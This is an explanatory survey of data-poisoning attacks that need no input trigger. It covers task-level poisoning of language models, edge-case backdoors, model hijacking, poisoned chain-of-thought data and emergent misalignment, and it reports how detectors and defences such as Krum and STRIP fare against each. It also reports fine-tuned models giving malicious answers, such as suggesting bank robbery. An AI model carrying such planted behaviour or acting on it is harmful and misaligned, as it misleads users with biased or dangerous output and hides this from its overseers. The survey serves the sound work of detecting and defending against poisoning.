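# Detecting poisoning attacks that use out-of-domain samples instead of input triggers

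## What poisoning without an input trigger is, and what a defender can inspect

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters samples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the finished model does something its owner never intended. Language models are easy targets because developers routinely fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller dataset) with material from public repositories that nobody has read line by line. Most methods for detecting poisoned models search for a special input pattern that triggers the attacker's behaviour, but some attacks use no such pattern.

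Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on 1,000 harmless instructions with good answers, covering 20 tasks. An attacker adds ten more examples, each pairing a request for a poem on a given title with a presentable poem that mentions Guatemala. None of the original 1,000 examples asks for a poem. After training, the model still handles its other tasks normally, but when a user asks for a poem, the poem often mentions Guatemala. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such cases in *PoisonForge*. In a typical case, about 3,000 of the 171,000 training tokens (word fragments) come from the poisoned examples.

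NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the classic attack on image classifiers to BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017. They pasted a small patch onto some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is so effective because the patch is easy to learn and is the only thing in the image that predicts the label, since the rest of the image contradicts it. In one demonstration, a small yellow sticker on a stop sign made the classifier label it a speed limit sign.

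A *trigger* is a pattern, such as the sticker or a phrase in text, that an attacker can add to nearly any input to bring out the hidden behaviour. An *activation condition* is anything that makes the behaviour appear, including a trigger, a task, a topic or a kind of input. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only under an activation condition the attacker chose, a definition close to the one in *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026). By this definition, the sign classifier and the poem writer both have backdoors, but only the classifier has a trigger. The attack on the poem writer is *trigger-free*, and is also called *task-level poisoning* because a whole task activates it.

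NIST uses "backdoor poisoning" more narrowly, only for attacks with a pattern, and notes that these are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test inputs. The poem attack requires no control after training because ordinary users set it off by asking for poems.

Unlike an input trigger, a task instruction changes the correct answer when it is added to an input. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, so reading it as a speed limit is an error. Every poem example carries an instruction to write a poem, and a defender could attach that instruction to any question. But the question would then become a poem request, and a poem that mentions Guatemala is not an error. This is presumably why Sun and colleagues, in *Localize-and-Detect*, do not treat the task as a stretch of text that an auditor could insert or delete as a test.

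In symbols, the training set D is the union of a clean set C and a much smaller poisoned set P:

D = C ∪ P, with |P| ≪ |C|

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes poisoned training sets in general this way, including those used in patch attacks. Task-level poisoning also requires that the instructions in C come from a distribution T_benign and those in P from a distribution T_target. The two distributions have disjoint supports, so no instruction can come from both. A patched image, by contrast, is an ordinary image plus a small perturbation, and for most purposes it still lies among the clean images.

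The disjointness between the poisoned task and the rest of the data can also help a defender, because the poisoned examples can form a pattern even without an input trigger. *PoisonForge* (Sun and colleagues) describes these examples as indistinguishable from benign ones, since they contain no trigger. That may be true of each example alone, but together the ten examples belong to a task that no other example shares. In the version of the attack that plants one fixed word, the poisoned answers also print that word in capitals. A small task is not suspicious in itself, and a real dataset may hold hundreds of them.

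### Two meanings of “out-of-domain”

A model's *task domain* is the distribution of inputs its owner intends to use it on. This can differ from the domain of the clean training data. For example, the owner of a general assistant may well want it to write poems, even though the clean examples contain none. The term *out-of-domain sample* is therefore not very useful unless we specify which domain the sample falls outside.

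In the poem case, both the poison and the damage it causes lie outside the domain of the clean data. Tests on the tasks in the clean data will give normal results, so a defender also has to test tasks that the clean data doesn't cover.

"Out-of-domain" can also mean that the poison lies outside the domain in which the damage appears. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poison datasets in which each sample contains a question, a final answer and a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers. They rewrite only some of the chains of thought and leave the questions and correct answers unchanged. In their leading example, the altered samples concern organic chemistry, and the trained model gives biased recommendations when users ask about online privacy. For instance, it might suggest NordVPN when asked about securing a home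 wifi network. No training sample, clean or poisoned, shows the damaged task, so a defender who searches the data for bad privacy advice will not find any.

A defender who has the training data can detect the poem attack more easily than the chemistry attack. The ten poems show the behaviour the attacker wants, and their instructions differ noticeably from the rest. The chemistry questions are genuine, have correct answers, and appear among other training questions. The attacker changes only the reasoning, and a defender who notices the change would still have to work out how it affects a model in some other domain.

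### The “triggerless backdoor” of 2020

*Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) describes an older attack with a confusingly similar name, in which the condition that activates the backdoor is inside the network. The attack uses *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step and that developers normally disable once training ends. The attacker picks one or more target neurons and, for a random subset of training batches, switches off exactly those neurons and replaces the true labels with a label they choose. After training, the attacker leaves dropout running at a very low rate while the model makes predictions. Dropout occasionally switches off the target neurons by chance, and the model then outputs the attacker's label for whatever input it is processing.

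If each neuron drops out with probability R, and the attacker chose N target neurons in one layer, the backdoor should activate on any one query with probability R^N. With one target neuron and R = 0.1%, that is one query in a thousand, so an attacker who repeats a query 500, 1,500 or 2,500 times should succeed at least once with probability 39%, 78% or 92%. Salem and colleagues measured similar rates of roughly 46%, 80% and 92% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The formula no longer matches the results when there are many target neurons. Fifty of them at R = 10% give a probability of 10^-50 per query, yet on face images the attack still succeeded 15% of the time within 5,000 queries. Something other than all the target neurons dropping out together must produce the target label there, quite possibly the noise that such heavy dropout adds to every prediction.

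This attack has little in common with the poem attack except that neither uses an input trigger. It requires control of the training process and of the dropout setting at prediction time, but no poisoned data, so inspecting the training set would not reveal it. Disabling dropout at prediction time, however, should remove the activation condition. By contrast, the attacker in *PoisonForge* can insert samples but cannot change the base model's weights, the training algorithm, the order of the data or the system prompt.

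### What a defender may hold

How a defender obtained a model determines what they can inspect. A company that fine-tunes a public model on downloaded data has the data, the weights and the original model. A company that downloads a finished model has the weights, but usually not the data. A company that outsources training may supply a dataset but, as Cinà and colleagues point out, never learn which data the trainer actually used. A customer who rents access to a model through an interface can send queries and read the outputs.

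Cinà and colleagues list four things that a defender may have: the (poisoned) training data, a separate clean validation set, control of the training procedure, and the model's parameters. Their survey deals mostly with image classifiers, and the list omits the *base model* from which the suspected model was fine-tuned. This omission is serious for language models, which are ordinarily made by fine-tuning. The table leaves out control of training, because it is used more to resist poisoning than to detect it, and adds the base model and some other forms of access that detectors assume.

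| What the defender holds | What it allows | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reading and comparing individual samples | Damage in a domain that no sample shows |
| Clean samples | A reference for normal inputs and answers | Behaviour outside the domain of those samples |
| Weights | Searching for inputs that produce a chosen output; comparing parameters | What a given change in the parameters does |
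| Activations (the network's internal responses to an input) | Comparing how the model processes different inputs | Behaviour that none of the chosen inputs brings out |
| Query access | Reading answers, sometimes with token probabilities | Behaviour on prompts that nobody sends |
| Base model | Isolating what fine-tuning changed | Whether the change was malicious |
| Clean models trained in a similar way | Estimating how much harmless training changes a model | Whether the suspected model's training was really similar |

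Some detectors have requirements that are hard to meet. Sun and colleagues note in *Localize-and-Detect* that certain detectors need a target label that the defender knows or can enumerate. A sign classifier has a fixed list of classes that the defender can try one by one, but the poem writer could have learned to insert any word. Other detectors need clean models for calibration, or a labelled collection of clean and poisoned models to train a classifier on.

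The auditor in *Localize-and-Detect* needs much less access, only the ability to query the fine-tuned model and its base model, without seeing weights or training data. The stage that looks for the poisoned task needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. Besides this access, the method relies on an assumption about the attack, which is that the poisoned task is on the auditor's list of 141 candidate tasks.

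### What a detector can answer, and how to score it

Detectors try to determine which samples are poisoned, whether the model is poisoned, or what the hidden behaviour is. Goldblum and colleagues divide detection methods into the first two kinds. A developer can use a list of suspect samples to decide what to delete, but the list does not establish that the poison affected the model. Knowing that the model is poisoned does not show the developer which samples to delete. A description of the behaviour, such as "poems mention Guatemala", is more informative than either, and anyone with query access can check it.

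Cinà and colleagues distinguish six families of defence, three of which correspond fairly well to these questions. Training data sanitization looks for harmful samples, and model inspection checks whether the model has been compromised. Trigger reconstruction, which began with Neural Cleanse, recovers the trigger of a backdoored network and so describes at least the condition for the behaviour. Of the other three, robust training aims to prevent the damage and model sanitization aims to remove it. Test data sanitization filters out inputs that may carry a trigger, which is of no obvious help when the input is a plain request for a poem.

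Four measures recur in the experiments:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs meeting the activation condition on which the attacker's behaviour appears.
- Spillover rate is the share of other inputs on which that behaviour also appears.
- False positive rate is the share of clean samples, or of clean models, that a detector flags.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned item a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

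For the poem case, let S(x) be 1 if the model's answer to x contains the planted word, and 0 otherwise. ASR is the average of S over inputs from T_target, and the spillover rate is its average over inputs from T_benign. The attacker wants the ASR near 1 and the spillover near 0. *PoisonForge* (Sun et al.) counts only whole-word matches, so it may miss a poem about a "Guatemalan" village, and the true rate may be somewhat higher than the reported one.

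The false positive rate deserves more attention than it usually gets, because poison is rare and even a low rate can mean that most flagged examples are harmless. If a dataset contains ten poisoned poems and 1,000 clean examples, a filter that catches all ten poems and wrongly flags 5% of the clean examples will flag 60 examples, 50 of them harmless, even though its AUC is at least 0.95. Chaudhari and colleagues found the same problem when they used language models to rate the consistency of reasoning traces. The raters achieved meaningful detection only at high false positive rates, which meant discarding a substantial fraction of the clean data.

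## Attacks that out-of-domain inputs activate

Researchers built poisoning attacks without a trigger several years before the poem attack of May 2026, mostly against image classifiers. An *edge-case backdoor* makes a model mislabel one rare kind of natural input. *Model hijacking* makes a model perform a second, unrelated task for the attacker. The inputs that activate each of these attacks lie outside the domain of the clean training data, but in different ways, which affects who could notice the poison.

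### Rare inputs with wrong labels

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, introduced edge-case backdoors for *federated learning*, in which many people's devices jointly train one model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a sample of the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own private data and sends back the new weights, and the server averages them. If w is the current set of weights, w_i is the set that client i returns, and client i holds n_i of the n samples used in that round, the next model is

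w_next = w + Σ (n_i / n)(w_i − w)

The server never receives the data, so it cannot search the data for poison. It can inspect each client's *update*, the difference w_i − w, unless the system uses a secure form of averaging that hides individual updates too.

An input is an edge case if its probability under the input distribution is at most some small number p. Wang and colleagues exclude p = 0 because inputs from outside the distribution are easier to detect than inputs from its tail. So an edge case is missing from the clean training data but still belongs to the task domain. For example, CIFAR-10 has an aeroplane class but no images of Southwest Airlines planes. The owner of a CIFAR-10 classifier would still want it to recognise such a plane, and labelling the plane a truck would be an error.

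The experiments covered five tasks:

| Task and data | Clients | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" |
| Reading handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 3,383 | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| Classifying larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class |
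| Judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) | 1,948 | Positive tweets naming the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
| Predicting the next word (Reddit posts) | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | A disparaging word |

The rare samples were few: 196 photographs of planes (784 with rotated copies), 66 sevens and 200 tweets.

The two text tasks come close to having a trigger. A tweet about Lanthimos is a natural input, but anyone could also paste his name into another tweet. Wang and colleagues measured the effect only on tweets that were about him, so it is unclear whether the name alone would make the model label an unrelated tweet "negative". If it did, a search for trigger phrases might well find it. The old Swedish sevens have no such string, because the handwriting itself makes them unusual.

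Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who can only choose the data on a client, and a stronger one who also controls how the client trains and can therefore return any weights at all. Only the weaker attacker relies on data poisoning alone. They set these attackers against five defences:

- Norm clipping shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size.
- Krum keeps only the update that lies closest to the others.
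- Multi-Krum keeps several such updates.
- RFA replaces the average with a kind of median, so that an extreme update has less influence.
- Weak differential privacy adds a little random noise to the averaged model.

These all act on the weights and never check how the model responds to any input, so none is really a backdoor detector. This is understandable given how little the server holds.

When the attacker took part in one round out of ten, Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the data-only attack on CIFAR-10. Norm clipping and RFA slowed it, but the backdoor still built up over many rounds. On the tweets, only Krum stopped the data-only attack. The stronger attacker, who kept each update close to the shared model, got past every defence. Krum even helped this attacker, because it keeps a single update and discards the honest ones whenever it picks the attacker's. Across the five tasks, the attacks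 worked when 0.5–1% of the clients were malicious.

Krum stopped the data-only attack, but it also excluded honest clients. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest photographs to ten honest clients as well as the attacker. Krum never selected an update from any of the ten. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round. In another test, one honest client held 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum excluded both this client and the attacker, and the finished model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without Krum, the model recognised those planes better but also learned the backdoor. Enough random noise also suppressed the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy on aeroplanes in general, and more so on Southwest planes.

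Krum's rejections are the clearest early evidence that poison is hard to separate from unusual but harmless data. Krum rejected clients because their updates were far from the rest, and a client with rare photographs produces a distant update whether the labels are right or wrong. Correct labels do affect the model, though. When honest clients held half of the Southwest photographs, correctly labelled, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong, and it weakened further when they held 90%. A defender who could guess which rare inputs an attacker might choose could add correctly labelled examples of them, but there are a great many rare inputs.

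A developer who can read the training dataset is much better placed than the server to detect the attack. The developer can see the wrong label by looking at the photograph, and can also measure how rare the input is. Wang and colleagues fitted a probability model to the internal responses of a digit classifier and found that the Swedish digits were far less probable than ordinary test digits. A filter that used rarity alone would also flag correctly labeled Swedish digits, so it would need to check the label too. They also prove that detecting a backdoor is computationally hard in general, though their experiments do not depend on this result.

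### A second task hidden in an image classifier

In model hijacking, the attacker disguises the images themselves. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) trained classifiers to perform a second task without losing much accuracy on the first, in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*. For example, a classifier of everyday objects might also learn to read handwritten digits, with each digit assigned to an object class. If "bird" stands for 2, the attacker submits a disguised picture of a 2, receives the answer "bird" and translates it back to 2.

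The attacker's motive is to save the expense of running a model rather than to damage the owner's, since its accuracy on photographs hardly changes. Google's hosting prices in Europe at the time ranged from $0.11 to $2.44 an hour. The owner might also take the blame for an illegal or unethical service, such as recognising faces in pornography.

To make the disguises, the attacker trains a separate network that combines a cover image resembling the owner's data, such as a frog, with an image from the second task, such as the digit 2. The training objective has two terms. The *visual term* measures the pixel difference between the disguised image and the cover, so reducing it should make the disguised image look like a frog to a person. The *semantic term* measures the difference between the *features* of the disguised image and those of the digit, where features are the numbers that a late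 layer of an existing classifier computes from an image. Reducing this term should make the disguised image resemble a 2 to a neural network.

When the two tasks use similar kinds of images, these terms are not enough, because the features stay too close to those of the cover image. Salem and colleagues therefore add a third term that pushes the two sets of features apart.

These terms suggest which detectors could work. The visual term is designed to hide the disguised images from a person who looks through them or a filter that compares pixels, although Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the images contain unnatural artefacts. A filter that compares features has a better chance. If the attacker simply made the features match those of ordinary photographs, the model would have nothing from which to learn the second task. The disguised 2s in the class "bird" should therefore differ from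 the real birds in some feature space, but the defender may not know which one, because the attacker chose the network that supplied the features.

Salem and colleagues did not directly test this possibility. They measured the distance from each poisoned image to the nearest original image. With CIFAR-10 as the original data, the distance was 0.93 for plain digits and 0.51 for disguised ones. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it was 1.2 for plain digits and 0.77 for disguised ones. In a two-dimensional plot of the images, the disguised ones lay among the originals. Both comparisons appear to use the images themselves, not the features, so they mainly confirm that the visual term made the disguised digits look more like the original images.

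The attack worked very well with digits. A hijacked CIFAR-10 model classified 99% of disguised digits correctly and was 89.2% accurate on its original task, 0.5 percentage points below a clean model. A hijacked CelebA model classified 99.5% of them correctly and was 1.2 points more accurate than a clean model on its original task, perhaps because the extra data reduced overfitting.

Faces and everyday objects were harder to combine. The success rate was 73.7% in one direction and about 57–59% in the other. The paper is inconsistent about which direction is which, but in most of its results the higher rate is for a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels faces. That classifier also lost 3.8 points of accuracy on its original task. An owner might notice this loss by comparing the classifier with a clean model, but without one would have little reason to suspect anything.

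The hijacked models classify ordinary, undisguised digits with about 10% accuracy, which is what guessing among ten digits would achieve, so testing on them reveals almost nothing. The attack therefore activates only on pictures of digits that have passed through the attacker's disguising network. These disguised images share no fixed pattern, and Salem and colleagues point out that knowing one of them does not reveal the others.

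Model hijacking needs a large amount of poison, which is a practical weakness. The main experiments used 40,000 disguised images, or 44% of the combined training set when the original data is CIFAR-10. For digits, 10,000 images (17%) worked equally well, but for faces, cutting the number to 20,000 reduced the success rate from 73.7% to 63.2%. This much poison would be hard to add unnoticed. The second task also cannot have more classes than the first, and a workaround for this limit reduced the success rate to below 30%.

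As a defence, Salem and colleagues trained a denoising network on clean CIFAR-10 images and passed each query through it before classification. The attack's success rate dropped to 11.1% for digits and 18.4% for faces, close to guessing. But accuracy on the original task fell by 37.2% and 41.6% respectively, so few owners would accept this defence. These results suggest that the original and second tasks depend on much the same fine detail, which denoising removes.

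### Hijacking through a distilled dataset

*Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the number of images needed for hijacking. The attack uses *dataset distillation*, which compresses a large dataset into a much smaller synthetic one that trains a model nearly as well. Developers may download distilled datasets to save time and computing power. The attacker first produces disguised images with a visual and a semantic term, much as in the earlier attack. The attacker then distils them, so that each published image combines pieces of several disguised images.

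With 50 images per class, the attack success rate was above 96% on all the second tasks with ten classes and above 64% on those with 100 classes. Accuracy on the original task was at most 1.52 points below that of a model trained on clean distilled data of the same size. In one experiment, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the original task and handwritten digits as the second, the model was 67.84% accurate on the photographs and 98.81% on the digits. The low accuracy on photographs is mostly due to distillation, and a developer who chooses a distilled dataset presumably expects it.

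Fifty images per class means only 500 images for a ten-class problem, compared with 10,000 or more in the original attack. This comparison somewhat overstates the new attack's advantage, because the attacker's 500 images make up 100% of the victim's training set. It might be more accurate to say that the attacker needs to control all of a small dataset instead of part of a large one.

The attack also works when the distilled data is mixed with some clean data. Shi and colleagues varied the proportion of real images from 1% to 90% and found that the success rate fell only slightly up to 50%, then dropped sharply above 70%. They argue that developers who choose distilled data will add only a small amount of real data, because otherwise they would lose the efficiency gained from distillation. This is plausible, but they do not survey what developers do.

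The attack also worked on networks other than the one used for distillation. With digits as the second task, it succeeded 95.5% to 97.9% of the time on three other architectures. An attacker can therefore publish one dataset without knowing which model a victim will train on it.

Shi and colleagues plotted features from the victim model's second-to-last layer in two dimensions, and those of clean and poisoned distilled images mixed without forming separate clusters. This is better evidence of stealth than a pixel comparison, but it is not conclusive, because groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still be separable in the hundreds of dimensions from which the plot derives. The features also came from the hijacked model, which had learned to give both kinds of image the same label, whereas a defender could extract features with an unrelated network.

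They then tried STRIP, a defence designed for triggers. STRIP blends a suspect input with other images and measures how much the model's predictions vary. A strong trigger usually survives the blending, so the model keeps giving the attacker's label, and the low variation exposes the backdoor. Here, predictions for the poisoned images varied about as much as those for clean ones, as expected if blending destroys the fine detail that the second task depends on. This shows that an attack without a trigger evades a test for triggers, but it is little evidence of how the attack would fare against other tests.

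The other defence was differentially private training, which limits the influence of each sample and adds noise. Strict privacy settings ruined both the second task and the original one, while looser settings let both recover. The denoising defence against the 2021 attack failed in a similar way. Neither defence acts on the second task alone, and Shi and colleagues say no dedicated defence against model hijacking exists yet.

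### Poisoning one task in a language model

An attacker who poisons a language model at the task level does not need to disguise the inputs, because small tasks are not unusual in an instruction dataset. The attacker does want the poisoned answers to read naturally, so Sun and colleagues had one language model write them and another rate how well the planted word fitted in.

They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, each on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. For poems of medium length, they used 16 versions of the attack. The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. It was either one fixed term or any member of a category, such as any Central American country, and it appeared once or five times in each poisoned answer. They tested each model on 500 new poem requests, and on 500 requests from 50 other tasks to measure spillover.

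| Model | Highest ASR (%) | Mean ASR (%) | Mean spillover (%) | Mean benchmark change, up or down (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 91.5 | 46.5 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-2-32B | 91.0 | 47.6 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-2-14B | 90.5 | 52.2 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 43.8 | 1.38 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 84.9 | 33.7 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.5 | 41.6 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 80.7 | 37.1 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
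| Yi-1.5-9B | 77.5 | 32.7 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2-3B | 73.7 | 30.1 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.9 | 38.4 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8 | 35.8 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 25.9 | 1.33 | 2.0 |

The mean attack success rate (ASR) across all models and versions of the attack was 38.8%, but with the most effective version for each model, ASR exceeded 70% on every model except Mistral-7B. After Sun and colleagues controlled for the other variables, the correlation between model size and ASR was only 0.05 and not statistically significant.

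Mean spillover was 0.47%, although two models averaged more than 1% and the worst combination of model and attack reached 6.6%. Before fine-tuning, the models never produced the planted terms on the non-target tasks, so Sun and colleagues attribute all the spillover to the poison. They don't report this baseline for the poems. A clean model would surely use "birds", their fixed term for animals, in some poems, so part of the measured ASR for that word may not be due to the attack. The problem is much smaller for "Guatemala".

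The benchmark column covers MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, three standard multiple-choice tests. For this comparison, Sun and colleagues used one of the strongest attacks, which inserts the year 1997 five times in each answer. Scores changed by 1.0 point on average and rose about as often as they fell. The largest change, 3.4 points, was an improvement. This is good evidence that the poison does no general damage, but multiple-choice tests are unlikely to show how a model behaves when it writes poems.

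**Number of mentions.** Increasing the mentions in each poisoned answer from one to five more than doubled the attack success rate, from 26.0% to 57.7% for a fixed term and from 21.1% to 50.4% for a category. The extra mentions presumably also make the poison easier to find, since ten poems that each mention Guatemala five times stand out more than ten that each mention it once.

**Fixed terms and categories.** A category works better than a fixed term for some content and much worse for other content. With five mentions, "any year from 1970 to 2025" achieved 77.9%, against 64.5% for "1997". "Any male pop singer" achieved 12.7%, against 50.4% for "Michael Jackson". The models learned a general rule for years. The ten poisoned poems contained seven different years, but the trained models produced 39 different years on average. A defender who searches the outputs for one suspicious word would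 miss the attack, because each year appears only occasionally. With singers, the models mostly repeated the two or three names in the poison.

**Output length.** With a fixed term and one mention, the mean ASR fell from 33.7% for answers of 100 words to 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000. Sun and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since the planted word is a smaller part of a longer answer. To check whether long answers were simply harder to write, they kept the length at 1,000 words on one model and placed the word in the first fifth of every poisoned answer. The ASR for "Guatemala" rose from 15.4% to 55.6%. But placing the word in the last fifth also raised it, to 43.8%. So a consistent position may matter as much as an early one, and dilution may not be the whole explanation. A defender with the training data could also look for words that appear in a consistent position.

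**Choice of task.** The attack was weaker on two other writing tasks, with a mean ASR of 22.0% when the model expanded a summary into a story and 12.3% when it wrote a story around given facts. A request for a poem is about three words long and leaves nearly everything open, whereas given facts leave less room to bring in Guatemala. Short, open-ended requests are a good starting point for an auditor with limited time, although the evidence comes from only a handful of tasks.

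**Loss scope.** Fine-tuning reduces the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts each token. Many developers compute it only on answer tokens, as Sun and colleagues did in their main experiments. When they also included instruction tokens, the mean ASR across three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. They again suggest dilution as the reason, because the instructions contain no poison and now make up part of the training signal. The benefit was very uneven. ASR fell from 37.1% to 4.4% for Qwen-2-7B but only from 33.5% to 26.3% for Gemma-2-9B.

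A similar comparison concerns LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA gave a mean ASR of 43.1%, while training all the weights gave 4.7%. The learning rate was also ten times higher for LoRA, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from LoRA itself and how much from the higher rate. Comparing the fine-tuned models with the originals on standard benchmarks does not resolve this, because a model could keep its scores without having learned much from either the clean examples or the poison.

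Increasing the number of poisoned examples from ten to twenty raised the attack success rate (ASR) in seven of the eight versions tested on the fact-based stories. The largest rise was from 4.8% to 28.6%. In the eighth version the ASR fell from 19.6% to 9.0%, which suggests that results vary considerably by chance with so few examples.

Sun and colleagues did not test any detectors in *PoisonForge*, and the changes in loss scope and training method only weaken the attack. Three of these researchers study detection in *Localize-and-Detect*.

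### What a reviewer or a tester could notice

Edge-case samples would be the easiest to recognise individually, since a photograph of a plane labelled "truck" is obviously mislabelled, but in federated learning nobody is in a position to read the training data. The disguised images in a hijacking attack look roughly like the owner's own, though they have artefacts and their labels may not match what they appear to show. Odd-looking images in distilled data may not arouse suspicion, because clean distilled images are synthetic composites too. A reviewer would notice a poisoned poem only by comparing it with the others.

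Ordinary testing gives a different order, because a tester could easily come across the poem behaviour. If the planted word appears in 38.8% of poems, ten poem requests have about a 99% chance of producing it at least once, and will usually produce it three or four times. Even at an ASR of 12%, the chance of seeing it at least once is 72%. The tester has to think of asking for poems and then question why Guatemala keeps coming up, but needs no special equipment.

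Edge cases can also turn up in ordinary use, but much less often. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a Southwest plane, a random test set of 10,000 photographs has a 63% chance of including at least one. But the CIFAR-10 model that Wang and colleagues started with was 77.68% accurate, so it would already make more than 2,200 mistakes on a test set of that size. One more plane labelled as a truck would not stand out to a tester unless they grouped the mistakes by airline.

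Ordinary testing would almost never reveal a hijacked model's second task, because only the attacker's network produces the inputs that activate it. But the attacker has to keep sending these inputs to use the model, so an owner who stores incoming queries can search those too.

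## Poisoned data in one domain that changes behaviour in another

The chemistry problems that Chaudhari and colleagues altered bias a model's advice on online privacy, although none of the training questions is about privacy.

Since 2025, several groups have shown that fine-tuning a model on one subject often changes its behaviour on others. Their experiments differ mainly in how much of the eventual behaviour a careful reader could have seen in the data.

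### Altered reasoning in chemistry problems

Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 1,000 public problems with worked reasoning. They altered the reasoning in ten of these problems, all on organic chemistry. For a separate test on programming, they altered 200 of 20,000 samples, again poisoning 1% of the data. They asked each model 100 questions from the target task.

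| Samples with altered reasoning | Behaviour on the target task | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | Recommends a fictional chemistry textbook | 79 |
| Organic chemistry | Claims that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic | 43 |
| Organic chemistry | Recommends NordVPN in privacy advice | 69 |
| Organic chemistry | Claims that a VPN gives complete anonymity | 22 |
| Assorted programming tasks | Imports an unverified library in web-scraping code | 98 |

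The base model never showed any of the first four behaviours. The poisoned models recommended the textbook when users asked about learning chemistry, but never in response to 100 questions on other topics. Recommendations carried over better than false beliefs, perhaps because a false belief conflicts with correct information from the model's original training.

Standard tests would reassure a developer who downloaded the dataset to improve a model's reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the model that recommends NordVPN scored 88.2%, up from 78.0% for the base model. On AIME24, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, it scored 33.3%, up from 20.0%, a difference of four problems. The worked reasoning as a whole presumably produced these gains, and the poison was incidental to them.

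Further training on clean reasoning data lowered the ASR only from 81% to 80%. So a developer who builds on someone else's fine-tuned model could inherit the behaviour without seeing the dataset that caused it.

However, the altered reasoning contains the attacker's content, so the two domains are less separate than the questions and answers suggest. In one version of the attack, reasoning about the target topic follows the chemistry. In another, a language model blends the two, for instance by comparing protecting a chemical reaction with protecting research data. A text search for "NordVPN" would probably find the recommendation samples, but the defender would have to think of looking for VPN companies in chemistry problems and search the reasoning, which often runs to thousands of tokens per sample. The false-belief samples contain no brand name to search for.

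Chaudhari and colleagues tested two detectors that require no such guess on 100 poisoned and 100 clean samples. The first used *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. A threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned samples also flagged 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. The second used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the consistency of each chain of thought from 1 to 10. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught 4% of the poisoned samples. A looser threshold, with a false positive rate of 14%, caught 41% of the samples in which the added reasoning came at the end, but only 18% of the blended ones. In a dataset with ten blended samples and 990 clean ones, that threshold would flag about 139 clean samples and two poisoned ones.

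These rates seem to come from the harder case, in which the target topic was also chemistry. The blended samples received lower ratings when the target topic was unrelated. The clean samples covered physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles but apparently no chemistry, so differences between subjects may also have affected the results. The rater had the very broad task of looking for any inconsistency or needless digression. A narrower question, such as whether the reasoning recommends a product that the problem doesn't call for, might work better against advertisements.

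### Bad advice and malicious answers

A reader can at least see the product's name in the chemistry data, but in *emergent misalignment* the data shows one kind of bad behaviour and the model develops a much broader one. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. The vulnerabilities alone therefore can't explain the change, and the apparent intention behind them seems to matter.

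Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, although the grading rules excluded absurd answers, which the model gave more often after training on obviously wrong advice.

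Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured how often such answers occur. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions, ten times each. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. About 45% of the answers were misaligned by this measure, while the base model very rarely gave such answers. The questions were likely to draw out harmful answers, so the rate in everyday conversation would probably be lower.

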